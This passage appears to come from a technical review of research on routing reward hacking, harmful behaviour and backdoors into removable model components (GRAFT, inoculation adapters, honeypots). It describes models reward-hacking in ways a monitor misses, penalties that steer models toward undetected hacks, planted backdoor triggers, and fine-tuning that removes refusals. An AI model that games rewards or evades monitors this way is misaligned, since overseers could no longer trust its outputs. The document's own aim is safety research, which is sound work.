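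Each training step works like this:

1. With both adapters on, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, and the reward function scores them.
2. The monitor flags some of the attempts, but their rewards stay the same.
3. Flagged attempts update only the removable adapter, at double strength. All other attempts, including honest solutions, failures and missed hacks, update both adapters.
4. The model also attempts a separate anchor task that offers no way to hack. The removable adapter is off for these attempts, and only the kept adapter updates.

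After training, the developer deletes the removable adapter. The anchor task gives the kept weights practice at working without it.

#### Keeping the reward unchanged

Penalizing flagged hacks gives them less reward than missed ones, which steers the model toward hacks the monitor misses. GRAFT gives both the same reward. Blocking one of two equal adapters removes about half of the training signal from a flagged attempt, and the doubling in step 3 makes up for this. Without it, training would reinforce flagged hacks less than missed ones, which would have the same effect as a penalty.

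Ward and colleagues also had to change how their training algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts. GRPO scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for the same prompt. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a puzzle. Two are flagged hacks and one is an honest solution, each with a reward of 1, and the last fails and gets 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest solution scores +0.25 and the failure −0.75. Only those two attempts update the kept adapter, and together they mostly discourage it. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average, which becomes 0.5, and the two scores become +0.5 and −0.5. (GRPO then divides all the scores by a common factor.)

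#### Adjusting the optimizer

Adam's scaling by gradient size could cancel the routing, as in the earlier toy model. Suppose every attempt would contribute a gradient of 1 to each adapter without routing, and the monitor flags half of the attempts. With routing, the kept adapter gets an average gradient of 0.5 and the removable adapter gets 1.5. Adam would divide each average by its own size, so both adapters would take steps of the same size.

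GRAFT changes one term in Adam's running averages:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ḡ²

The step is proportional to m/√v, and the constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages. g is the routed gradient, and ḡ is what the gradient would have been without routing. Standard Adam uses g in both lines. In the example, ḡ is 1 for both adapters, so their steps stay at 0.5 and 1.5.

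#### Why the adapters are not LoRA

Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated hacking from honest work less well than groups of neurons did. Roland and colleagues had found little difference between the two, but their labels were complete, so the gap may be due to unlabeled data. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix W produce W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could be any matrices, an unflagged attempt would give both the same gradient, and the two adapters would learn the same thing from it. Real LoRA adapters are more restricted, but Ward and colleagues suspect that a weaker form of the effect builds up. Separate neurons avoid this, as in the earlier toy model with two weights per neuron.

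### Arithmetic puzzles with an 8-billion-parameter model

The largest reinforcement learning experiment trained Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic puzzles. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on example transcripts, which made its early hacking more consistent between runs. They ran GRAFT eight times and each rival method three times, with programming problems as the anchor task. They measured honest skill on a version of the puzzles where hacking was impossible.

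Without any intervention, the model used the detectable hack on most attempts, and two of the three runs collapsed. With GRAFT and both adapters on, it used that hack on up to 38% of attempts. After deletion of the removable adapter, all kinds of hacks together came to 1.6%. The model solved 79.2% of the puzzles, up from 60.2% at the start. (Elsewhere in the paper, Ward and colleagues put the gain at roughly 16 percentage points.)

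Two of the rival methods also encourage hacking during training and then remove the encouragement. Inoculation prompting uses an instruction, such as permission to pass the test by any means. Preventative steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal values. These numbers come from the average difference between attempts with and without hacks. Both methods reduced hacking without eliminating it, and their models solved fewer puzzles than GRAFT's.

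The control run described earlier, which had the same two adapters but no routing, solved as many puzzles as GRAFT's model. It did worse only on hacking, which occurred in about 22% of its attempts.

#### Little to absorb

These results provide very little evidence about unlabeled learning, because the kinds of hacks that the monitor misses never became common in GRAFT's training, even with both adapters on. Ward and colleagues attribute this to preempted exploration. Once a model earns full reward with a hack that the monitor detects, switching to one that the monitor misses wouldn't increase its reward. The model therefore produces few missed hacks for training to reinforce. This can't happen with a fixed dataset, which contains the same missed examples whatever the model does.

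The missed kinds made up only about 2.8% of attempts at the start. By the end, hacks of all kinds made up 1.6%, so the missed kinds had become rarer, but this may be because the model was solving more puzzles honestly. The experiment therefore shows that routing prevented the kept weights from learning flagged hacks, and that leaving the reward unchanged didn't encourage other kinds.

That is still useful to a developer, but it probably depends on the detectable hack being at least as easy and rewarding as the ones the monitor misses. If a missed hack earned more reward, training would favor switching to it.

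GRAFT's lead over inoculation prompting was also specific to this setting. In a second version of the task, half of the prompts stated that only the arithmetic answer would count, and hacks on those prompts earned no reward. All the methods then solved about the same number of puzzles, and inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on hacking too. This is probably because every model now had prompts on which only honest work earned reward, however often it hacked on the rest.

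### The same models on programming problems

Ward and colleagues also tested the puzzle-trained models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, presented in the same format as the puzzles. The table shows the total for all the kinds of hacks they counted.

| Training on the puzzles | Hacks on HumanEval | Hacks on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.4% | 11.5% |
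| No intervention | 29.2% | 62.9% |
| Reward penalty | 7.4% | 39.3% |
| Preventative steering | 18.0% | 42.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0% | 24.8% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | 3.0% | 24.5% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT, removable adapter deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Anchor task only, no puzzles | 0.7% | 8.8% |

On LeetCode, the removable adapter mostly produced a hack that the puzzles did not allow, but how strongly it did so varied a lot across the eight runs. With both adapters on, the hack rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points on LeetCode and nearly 8 on HumanEval. So a developer couldn't count on any one run to produce an adapter that covers new kinds of hacks.

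Judging a model by what its monitor detects can be misleading. The penalized model never used the detectable hack on the puzzles, but on LeetCode it hacked more than three times as often as the starting model.

GRAFT's low hack rate on LeetCode is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because its anchor task trained the kept adapter on LeetCode problems in a form that made hacking impossible. Training on the anchor task alone did even better on both LeetCode and HumanEval. HumanEval gives a fairer comparison with the other methods, although hack rates there are lower and the differences between methods are smaller.

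### Six small tasks in which missed hacks persist

Better evidence about unlabeled learning comes from SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model with 135 million parameters. Ward and colleagues trained it on six simple tasks, including three-digit addition, sorting numbers and answering questions about cities. Another task is answering questions about everyday objects. A correct answer earns 1 point, but on questions about color the reward function also adds 0.1 points for each of four filler words, including "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detects all of them except "indeed". When trained with a penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently.

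Half of the prompts in every task gave no reward for hacking. The researchers ran 128 of every 640 attempts with the removable adapter off and penalized any that were flagged. These attempts used the same task and took the place of a separate anchor task.

Models trained with penalties, or with flagged attempts filtered out, hacked almost exclusively in the ways the monitor missed. Two adapters without routing learned both the detectable and the missed hacks. GRAFT had the lowest hack rates of any method after deletion, and its models still improved at the tasks.

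In some of these tasks, the model kept producing hacks that the monitor missed throughout GRAFT's training. Each one earned its reward and updated both adapters, so preempted exploration can't explain why deleting the removable adapter stopped the hacks. Inoculation or the narrower kind of absorption could explain it, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The penalty in the anchor attempts is an unlikely cause, because it applied only to detectable hacks. In a further test, the anchor attempts had no penalty and used only prompts that gave no reward for hacking. GRAFT's models still didn't hack after deletion, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor attempt.

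However, the missed hacks were very similar to the detected ones. In the object task, they differed by a single word. In the sorting task, the hack was to copy the unsorted list, and the monitor missed it if the model put a separator such as a comma between the numbers. A component needs to generalize very little to cover both versions.

#### Changing what the monitor catches

Ward and colleagues tested how much the choice of blind spot mattered by swapping the detectable and missed hacks in three tasks. GRAFT's results mostly held in two of them, but in the addition task the model hacked about 60% of the time. They attribute the results in the first two tasks to the large share of hacks that the monitor could still detect. Before training, the newly detectable hacks made up about 41% and 67% of all hacks in those tasks, compared with 19% in the addition task.

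The starting share can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT worked in the object task, where only about 20% of hacks were detectable at first. The share later in training, once hacks have become common, may matter more. The researchers had set up the original tasks so that ordinary training led to a high rate of detectable hacks, which gives the removable adapter plenty of labeled examples. A developer can't control which hacks a model discovers in this way.

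In another test, the monitor had random gaps as well as the blind spot, flagging each detectable hack only 50%, 25% or 10% of the time. GRAFT models hacked less than the penalized models at every detection rate. At 10%, GRAFT often still reduced hacking considerably, though in many cases the model was worse at the task itself.

The comparison with penalties is somewhat unfair at these low rates, because the penalty was fixed at 2 points. When the monitor flags one detectable hack in ten, the average penalty per detectable hack is only 0.2 points, while a hack could earn up to 0.3 points in three of the tasks. A larger penalty might have further reduced the detectable hacks, but not those in the blind spot.

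Leaving the reward unchanged can also keep a model from learning the real task, because it hacks instead. In a harder version of the sorting task, the model copied the list on every prompt, including those where copying was not a rewarded hack. It never produced a sorted list, so training had no correct answers to reinforce, and GRAFT could not fix that. Penalized models did slightly better.

### Coding transcripts with a 32-billion-parameter model

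The last experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed set of transcripts. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on transcripts of stronger models working on coding tasks. Of these transcripts, 50% were honest, 10% were labeled hacks and 40% were unlabeled hacks. The labeled hacks were a random sample of all the hacks, so this test had no blind spot, but it did rule out preempted exploration because the transcripts were fixed. The anchor updates used a random 1% of the unlabeled transcripts, including hacks.

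They tested the models on 99 new tasks, each with a weakness in its grading that a model could exploit. In one version of the test, they prompted the models to look for such weaknesses and avoid the intended solution.

With that prompt, GRAFT's model never hacked and always tried to solve the task honestly. The original Qwen3-32B and a model trained only on the honest transcripts each hacked on roughly 30% of tasks. A model trained with two adapters but no routing hacked on roughly 80% after one adapter was deleted. GRAFT's model also solved as many tasks correctly as the model trained on honest transcripts.

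Without the prompt, the methods were hard to tell apart because almost all of them hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. The two exceptions were ordinary training on all the transcripts and training after filtering out only the labeled hacks. The adapters without routing also stayed below about 5%, and they solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did.

Each method had a single training run, so a second run could turn out differently. Even for this model, zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The same caution applies to GRAFT's advantage over the inoculation adapter, the frozen adapter from the earlier comparison.

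#### A result better than perfect filtering

Absorption alone would not explain a rate of zero. If the removable adapter had absorbed everything the model learned from hacks, the kept weights should have behaved like a model trained only on honest transcripts, which hacked on 30% of tasks when prompted to. Ward and colleagues note that refusing to hack on request may even be undesirable, since the model is then failing to follow instructions.

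One possible explanation is that the kept adapter learned to push against the removable one. A simple model shows how this could happen. Let r and f be the amounts that the kept and removable adapters add to the model's tendency to hack, so that the probability of a hack is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r + f)))

The 90 unlabeled transcripts update both adapters, and the 10 labeled hacks update only the removable one, at double strength. In each pass through the data, the changes are then proportional to

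Δr = 40 − 90p and Δf = 60 − 110p

The two changes cancel when p is 0.5, which matches the share of hacks in the data. The model then looks stable with both adapters on, but each pass still lowers r by 5 and raises f by 5. After deletion only r remains, so the longer the training, the closer the probability of a hack gets to zero. The anchor updates, at 1% of the total, are too few to stop this.

A real model is far more complicated, and Ward and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the kept adapter could have learned a good deal from the 40 unlabeled hacks and still produce no hacks, because a stronger push in the other direction hides what it learned. Routing would still have caused the good behavior, but the absence of hacks would not measure absorption. A relearning test could check for this hidden learning.

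## Components that work without labels on the training data

Shilov and colleagues point out that labeling harmful data is expensive at scale. Methods that tie components to individual examples need no labels, but they fail when bad examples share a pattern. Other designs also leave the training data unlabeled, but rely on a small separate set of bad examples, the component's starting values, groups of similar documents, or the limits of a module too weak to learn anything difficult.

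### Adapters that learn the bad behavior first

Suppose a developer has 100 examples of harmful answers and a large fine-tuning dataset that nobody has checked. The developer can train an adapter on the 100 examples, freeze it, and leave it on while fine-tuning the model on the unchecked data. The adapter inoculates the model by making harmful answers likely in advance, but it can't absorb anything from the new data because it is frozen.

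In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) called such adapters security vectors. They trained a LoRA adapter on 100 harmful answers. With the adapter on, they then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model that normally refuses harmful requests. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model, tested with the adapter off, gave an answer that GPT-3.5 rated as maximally harmful, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

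| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With a security vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful answers | 55% | 0% |
| 10 examples of total obedience | 60% | 0% |
| 100 invented personal profiles | 4% | 0% |
| The profiles and 1,000 harmful answers | 54% | 0% |

The ten obedience examples train the model to act as an "absolutely obedient agent", and none of them is harmful in itself. With the security vector, the model took on that name but still refused to explain how to shoplift. It also learned all the profiles, so the security vector didn't block all learning.

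These results are stronger evidence about behavior than about knowledge. Llama-2-7B-Chat could probably already write harmful answers, so fine-tuning mainly had to undo its refusals. That is a single shared pattern, which may be why 100 examples were enough to cover it. The adapter didn't block every effect of the harmful data. The model's score on grade-school math fell from 22.2% to 20.5% with the adapter and to 19.6% without it.

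The adapter protected the model less well when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a learning rate five times higher than the one they had used to train the adapter. The model became more harmful, though much less so than without the adapter. A new adapter trained at the higher rate restored the protection. The model's weights had probably moved too far for the first adapter to keep making harmful answers likely.

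Smaller errors may not fully explain the zeros in the table. Zhou and colleagues used the optimizer Adafactor, which, like Adam, scales up gradients that are consistently small. In the run with only harmful answers, the updates could therefore have been fairly large even when the model's errors were small. Perhaps the remaining errors concerned the wording of particular answers and no longer pushed the model toward answering harmful requests in general.

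#### Nine tests of inoculation adapters

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design on more models and with better controls in *Inoculation Adapters*. They froze the original model and the first adapter, then trained a second adapter, the task adapter, which they kept. Every example in their datasets shows both a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as dangerous advice written in French. Labels would not help here, because filtering out examples with the unwanted trait would discard the whole dataset.

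| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating levels of confidence | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Writing in capitals |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
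| Llama-3.1-70B | French | A letter cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Writing in capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, before instruction training | Writing in capitals | Flattering the user |

"Misalignment" here means that a model trained on one kind of bad advice starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

In most setups, the first adapter trained on about 5,000 examples of the unwanted trait from a different source than the main dataset. In six setups, Riché and colleagues also tried examples built from the main dataset's own prompts. These worked no better on average, so a developer could probably reuse one adapter for several datasets.

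The adapter learns whatever its training examples have in common, so they still need some care. The Gemma model didn't yet follow instructions reliably, so an adapter trained on flattering answers would have learned to follow instructions too. The researchers therefore added a temporary adapter for instruction following while they trained the one for flattery.

They compared three versions of the method. The plain inoculation adapter is always on at full strength. The gated version has a small trainable gate that turns parts of the adapter up or down for each token:

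Δ(x) = B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), where g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

A and B are the frozen adapter's matrices, x is the layer's input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The function σ keeps every entry of g between 0 and 1, and training adjusts only W and b. The complementary-gated version also turns the task adapter down wherever it turns the frozen one up:

Δ(x) = B_I(g(x) ⊙ A_I x) + B_T((1 − g(x)) ⊙ A_T x)

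Here, I is the inoculation adapter and T is the task adapter. If an entry of g is 0.9, the matching part of the task adapter runs at a tenth of its strength, and the gradient that reaches the adapter's weights through that part also shrinks to a tenth. This amounts to a soft form of gradient routing that uses a learned gate instead of labels.

On average across the nine setups, the plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly, but the model also learned less of the wanted trait than with inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The gated version preserved about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. With complementary gates, the model learned about as much of the wanted trait as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the gates suppressed the unwanted one about as much as preventative steering did.

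The confidence intervals on these averages are wide, and Riché and colleagues say it is unclear how much better their adapters are than the best competing methods. Where the unwanted trait was misalignment, the intervals for single setups are probably too narrow, because they treat 480 answers to 48 questions as independent. However, the competing methods had an advantage in four setups, where the researchers used the best result from three prompts for both prompting and steering but trained only one inoculation adapter per setup.

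#### What may stay hidden in the task adapter

Riché and colleagues replaced the inoculation adapter with a random one of the same size and got about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. But an adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait. The researchers suggest that some of what the task adapter learns may work only when the other adapter is present.

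They also suggest that anything the task adapter does learn about the unwanted trait builds on the frozen adapter and becomes useless once the frozen adapter is removed. This co-adaptation would help the developer, but it would also mean that part of the unwanted learning is still in the kept weights, where fine-tuning might bring it back.

The researchers tested for hidden traits by changing the prompt. Inoculation prompting does badly on this test because a model trained with an instruction to be evil can misbehave when a later prompt merely resembles that instruction, or even when it tells the model not to be evil. In three setups, the plain adapter produced no such triggers. The gated version produced weak triggers in one setup and the complementary-gated version produced clear ones in two, though they were much weaker than those left by inoculation prompting.

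An automated auditor also held 20 conversations with each of several models. Its most effective prompts didn't make models trained with the plain or gated adapter significantly more harmful than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence. A relearning test would check more directly whether any harmful learning remains in the task adapter.

### Starting values that favor the component

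In the earlier toy model with two weights per neuron, whichever side started with a larger weight learned faster. This suggests that a removable component could absorb unwanted behavior from unlabeled data if it starts with a tendency toward that behavior and the model is then trained as usual.

A small independent experiment in 2026 tried this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems, where the model could cheat by replacing the function that tested its solution. The experimenter wrote about 20 pairs of solutions, each with one hacked and one clean, and averaged the difference in the model's internal values across the pairs to get a direction that should point from clean solutions toward hacked ones.

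The first attempt used this direction as an automatic labeler for gradient routing. Hacking fell to zero after deletion, compared with 32% without routing, but it also fell to zero with a direction computed from text about vampires and werewolves. To save time, the experimenter had added four hacked solutions from another source to each early batch, but no clean ones. Any direction that separated the added solutions from the model's own writing could therefore succeed, even if it was unrelated to hacking.

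With that flaw removed, the direction was a poor labeler. Labeling was measured with a score that combines precision and recall, gives more weight to precision, and has a maximum of 1. The best direction made without labels scored 0.45, and the vampire direction scored 0.37. Even a direction fitted to the true labels scored at most 0.69.

The experimenter then dropped the labeler and used the direction only to set an adapter's starting values. One half of the adapter started with the direction pointing toward hacking, and the other half with the opposite sign. Every attempt updated both halves. After 30 training steps, the model hacked on 52.9% of attempts. Resetting the first half to its starting values reduced this to 19.5%, and the model then solved the problem honestly on 17.2% of attempts.

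That is a 63% reduction without labels on the training attempts, but a control with the signs reversed makes the result much less impressive. If the direction had decided where hacking ended up, reversing it should have left most of the hacking in the half that stayed. Instead, the reversed model hacked on 22% of attempts and solved 15%. The experimenter saw some effect of the sign, but the test used only 32 prompts, and the two models' hacking rates differ by less than one prompt's share of the total.

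A simpler explanation is that two similar halves each learn part of the hack, so deleting either one removes much of it. An even split would leave about 26%, fairly close to both results. There was no control adapter whose halves both started from ordinary random values. The closest is Ward and colleagues' control with two unrouted adapters, where deleting one also left much of the hacking.

### Groups of similar documents

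An algorithm can sort documents by topic without labels showing which topics are harmful. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), from the German research center CISPA, combines this clustering with gradient routing. The method groups the training data by meaning and divides the model's parameters into separate blocks. A small trained router then selects the block that gets the main gradient update for each group, while the forward pass still uses every block.

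When someone asks to remove a training example, the developer freezes the router and applies an existing unlearning method only to the block that holds the example's group, without deleting the block. On TOFU and MUSE, two standard tests of unlearning, this preserved more of the model's general usefulness than the same kind of unlearning without blocks. Forgetting and the remaining privacy risk were about the same.

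Clustering therefore postpones labeling until after training, but the developer has to identify a harmful document before removing it. Clustering could still help with harmful documents that were missed. If a harmful virology paper is grouped with 20 similar ones that nobody noticed, their main updates all went to the same block. But that block would also hold much of the model's ordinary virology knowledge, and the reported tests only cover removing known examples.

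*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* also groups data, but so that it can be removed exactly. Its method, ClAMU, clusters fine-tuning tasks and serves a separate merged model for each cluster. This avoids incomplete unlearning, but here too someone has to specify what to delete.

### Weak modules that learn the easy pattern

Research on backdoors, which are triggers that an attacker plants in the training data, offers a way to separate out bad examples that nobody has labeled. A network usually learns the trigger before the real task, so a module that can learn only easy patterns might learn the trigger and little else.

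Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, showed why this can work in language models. Judging whether a film review is positive requires understanding the sentence, while responding to a trigger such as the meaningless word "bb" only requires detecting one word, and the lowest layers of a language model already represent words and phrases. The researchers trained small classifiers on the internal values at different layers of RoBERTa, an older language model. Classifiers on the lowest layers learned the poisoned examples within about 300 steps but did badly on clean reviews.

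They turned such a classifier into a "honeypot" attached to the first layer. Its loss is

(1 − p^q)/q

where p is the probability it gives the recorded answer and q is 0.5. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each gradient by p^q, or √p. An example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.04 keeps 20%. The honeypot therefore concentrates on examples it already finds easy.

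After a warm-up period, the main classifier skips any example on which the honeypot's loss is less than a tenth of the main classifier's recent average loss. If that average is 0.5, a poisoned review with a honeypot loss of 0.01 has a ratio of 0.02, so the main classifier skips it. A clean review with a honeypot loss of 0.6 has a ratio of 1.2, so the main classifier trains on it as usual. This protection is closer to data filtering, with the honeypot supplying the labels, although Tang and colleagues say that the honeypot absorbs the backdoor.

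Absorption and inoculation are closer to what happens in denoised product-of-experts, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*. They train a shallow model, made of the first few layers of a language model, together with a full-sized main model. During training, the two make a joint prediction:

p̂ = softmax(log p + β log b)

where p and b are the probabilities from the main and shallow models, and β sets the shallow model's influence. Suppose β is 1, there are two possible answers, and the main model gives each a probability of 50%. If the shallow model has learned the trigger and gives the attacker's answer 99%, the joint prediction is also 99%. The slope for the main model's score on that answer shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01. On a clean example where the shallow model gives both answers 50%, the main model learns as usual. After training, the developer uses the main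 model alone. ("Denoised" refers to extra steps that limit the harm from the attacker's wrong answers.)

The table shows how often a trigger still produced the attacker's answer on film reviews. Without a defense, it did so more than 91% of the time in every case.

| Trigger | Honeypot, RoBERTa | Product-of-experts, BERT | Product-of-experts, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 6.6% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
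| Inserted sentence | 7.7% | 12.6% | 15.3% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 22.9% | 23.0% | 19.5% |
| Biblical style | 20.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of the first three | not tested | 12.7% | 16.3% |

More of the backdoor seems to remain when the trigger is subtler, but part of that difference comes from the test. Rewriting a review to fit an unusual structure can obscure its meaning, so even a model without a backdoor misclassifies some of the rewritten reviews. When trained only on clean data, Liu and colleagues' BERT model gave the attacker's answer on 25.2% of them. Relative to that baseline, their defended model had no measurable backdoor left.

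The honeypot has to be weak enough. It worked well on layers 0 to 3, but attacks succeeded more often when Tang and colleagues placed it on layers 4 to 6. The cutoff for skipping examples also matters. Halving it to 0.05 let the word trigger work 35% of the time, and raising it to 0.8 cut accuracy on clean reviews from 94% to 67%. The researchers also tried to defeat their own defense by using fewer poisoned examples, giving half of them correct answers, and showing only part of the trigger in training. Combining all three raised the attack's success rate to 25%.

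Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) found in *Trap and Replace* that a component can also be too weak. They split an image classifier into a large stem and a small head that produces the answer. During training, the stem also had to supply enough detail for another module to reconstruct the image, which discouraged it from discarding everything except the trigger. The trigger ended up mostly in the head, which they then replaced with a new one trained on a small set of clean images.

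Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 98% to 5%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 89% to 83%. A one-layer head couldn't hold the trigger, and the four attack types tested still succeeded at least 96% of the time. Without the reconstruction task, replacing the head left success rates between 27% and nearly 100%. The method isn't label-free in the ordinary sense, since someone has to verify the clean images, which amounted to 5% of the training set.

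### Harmful knowledge that is hard to learn

All three defenses worked on classifiers whose unwanted behavior was easier to learn than the real task, but dangerous virology is harder to learn than ordinary text. Suppose a missed paper contains the phrase "influenza virus" and, later, the exact temperature for a dangerous procedure. A shallow model might give the word "virus" a probability of 90% after "influenza", and the correct temperature a probability close to zero. In a product-of-experts, the main model would then learn less about the phrase, which is harmless and common, and would get nearly the full training signal for the temperature. A honeypot could be worse still, because it would make the main model skip easy text and train on the difficult parts.

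Weak modules look more promising for reward hacking, where cheating can be much easier than solving the problem. For example, copying an unsorted list takes less skill than sorting it. But some honest solutions are also easy, and a weak module would absorb those too.

The component has to be strong enough to learn a difficult ability, and Riché and colleagues' experiments include a useful test of this. They use a cipher that moves the first letter of each word seven places along the alphabet, the second eight, and so on, so the French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". The training answers were in French and written entirely in this cipher. The model could not write in the cipher when prompted, and the researchers wanted it to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher.

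All three kinds of inoculation adapter achieved this, even though this training included no ordinary French words. Inoculation prompting failed because an instruction can't bring out an ability the model doesn't have.

The adapter needed 48,096 examples of the cipher, about ten times as many as in the other setups. There was also little ability to keep out of the model, since even ordinary fine-tuning on 50,000 examples brought the quality of the decoded French only slightly above 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cipher is a single rule, so the adapter could learn all of it from text unrelated to the main dataset, which isn't possible for a fact that appears in only one document.

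## What removal costs the rest of the model

A component strong enough to learn a difficult harmful ability can also learn useful things, and deleting it removes both. Even if it learned nothing useful, deleting it can damage the rest of the model because the remaining weights have come to depend on its output (co-adaptation).

### Two ways to lose ability

The earlier toy network, which outputs (a + b)x from a kept weight a and a removable component b, can show both losses. This time, the developer wants the model to learn the correct output, x.

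If ordinary text updates both weights equally from zero, each reaches 0.5. The full network then works perfectly, but deleting b removes half the skill.

To illustrate co-adaptation, suppose that ordinary text never updates b. The component has learned from forget data to add 0.3 to the output, and it also adds 0.3 on ordinary text. The kept weight therefore learns to supply only the remaining 0.7. Deleting the component leaves an output of 0.7, whereas a kept weight trained without the component would have reached 1.

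This second loss builds up gradually. With a step size of 0.01, the shortfall after N steps on ordinary text is 0.3(1 − 0.99^N). That is 0.03 after ten steps, 0.19 after 100 and almost 0.3 after 1,000.

### The gradient-masking experiment

Ghosal and colleagues encountered co-adaptation before they settled on Memorization Sinks, when they tried gradient masking with their 344-million-parameter story model. They divided the neurons in each MLP layer into two groups. The 100 repeated stories updated only the memorization neurons, and the 20,000 stories that appeared once updated only the general neurons, but all the neurons were active for every story.

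Even before any deletion, this model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and ended with a much higher loss on unseen stories. Each repeated story appeared 128 times, so the rule kept the general neurons from learning from about 39% of the training sequences. Those sequences were useful training data, because an ordinary model did better on unseen stories when its training included them.

Deleting the memorization neurons made the model worse at unseen stories, and the damage grew as training went on. This happened even though ordinary stories had never updated those neurons, so keeping the learning separate was not enough to make the neurons safe to delete.

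### Why separate training doesn't prevent dependence

Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear network. Its first layer is fixed and turns each input into two sets of features, h_gen and h_mem. Only the second layer learns, and its output is

f = W_gen h_gen + W_mem h_mem

Both matrices start at zero, and the loss is the squared error. The single memorized example updates only W_mem, and all the others update only W_gen.

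After the memorized example, W_mem stays fixed, but it still adds to the output on later examples. The update to the kept matrix depends on the error of the whole output:

ΔW_gen = γ(y − W_gen h_gen − W_mem h_mem) h_genᵀ

where γ is the step size and y is the correct answer. A network that never saw the memorized example would make the same update without the W_mem term. At every step, W_gen therefore makes a small adjustment for a component that the developer is going to delete.

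The theorem compares the network after deletion with one that saw the same examples in the same order, except for the memorized one. If N steps have passed since the memorized example, their outputs differ by at least

Nγ(1 − γ)^N c²‖x‖

where c is the smallest overlap between any two examples, which the proof assumes is positive. In the main text, the researchers summarize the result as a gap that grows at least in proportion to N. The bound they prove does so only at first. With a step size of 0.01, it peaks after about 100 steps and is close to zero after 1,000. It is a minimum, so the actual gap doesn't have to shrink, and in the two-weight example it levels off at the component's full contribution. The theorem gives a good reason to expect co-adaptation, but the experiment is better evidence that it gets worse with training.

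### How far the criticism reaches

In this experiment, the model always processed ordinary text with the component on, but never updated the component on that text. SGTM, by contrast, turns the component off for labeled retain data and updates both the component and the kept weights on unlabeled text.

The two-weight example suggests that both differences matter. Suppose 10% of ordinary text runs with the component off. If the component's weight is fixed at 0.3, the kept weight needs to be 1 on that text and 0.7 on the rest, and it settles at 0.73. If unlabeled text can also change the component, training can reduce the 0.3 to 0. Only a kept weight of a = 1 and a component weight of b = 0 fit both kinds of text, so after enough training, deleting the component doesn't change the model's output.

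The same process slowly moves any useful skill the component picked up into the rest of the model. With both weights starting at zero and a step size of 0.01, the full network has almost learned the task after 200 steps, when a is only 0.56. a takes about 4,600 steps to reach 0.95. The example also assumes that the component can stop affecting ordinary text without losing what it learned from forget data, which is probably easier for Spanish than for virology.

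The theorem therefore doesn't cover SGTM. The rest of the model may still depend somewhat on the removable component, because in Shilov and colleagues' experiments the model processed most of the harmless text with that component on.

The complaint about slower learning applies more directly to SGTM, because it also keeps labeled forget data from updating almost all of the kept weights. How much this slows learning depends on the data. The repeated stories were the same kind of text the model was supposed to learn, so blocking them was especially wasteful.

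Roland and colleagues measured how much removal weakens the rest of the model by varying how often labeled data on a restricted topic could update GRAM's kept weights. With the children's stories, the compute ratio on general stories was 0.90 when the labeled data never updated those weights and 0.97 when it always did. But the ratio on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, and fine-tuning raised the 0.89 to 0.97, which left very little of the removal in effect.

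### Practicing without the component

GRAM deals with co-adaptation by switching a random module on for only some batches of general text. When Roland and colleagues never switched a module on for these batches, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module deleted, but 0.87 with one module active. When a module was on for 40% to 80% of the batches, both scores were about 0.93. When one was always on, the score with every module deleted dropped to 0.79.

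A developer who plans to delete every module would choose the first setting if only general ability mattered. Running the modules on general text also improved removal a little, lowering the score on removed topics from 0.77 to 0.71 over the whole range. In a separate test, the researchers raised a trained module's strength from zero to full. The model regained the restricted ability and its general performance didn't change, so the kept weights did not depend much on that module.

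Memorization Sinks uses a similar remedy, keeping each sink off for most sequences so that the shared neurons can't depend on it. Deleting the sinks still did more harm in smaller models, but Ghosal and colleagues found that it harmed those models less than removing memorization neurons identified after ordinary training.

### Repairing the model after deletion

Brief fine-tuning can repair some of the damage, and how quickly it does so helps distinguish the two losses. Cloud and colleagues' virology model recovered nearly all its general ability after fine-tuning on about four million tokens and a little retraining on biology papers. That is far too little text to reteach much general knowledge to a model trained on billions of tokens, so most of the damage must have come from kept weights that still had the knowledge but were poorly adjusted to working without the removed ones.

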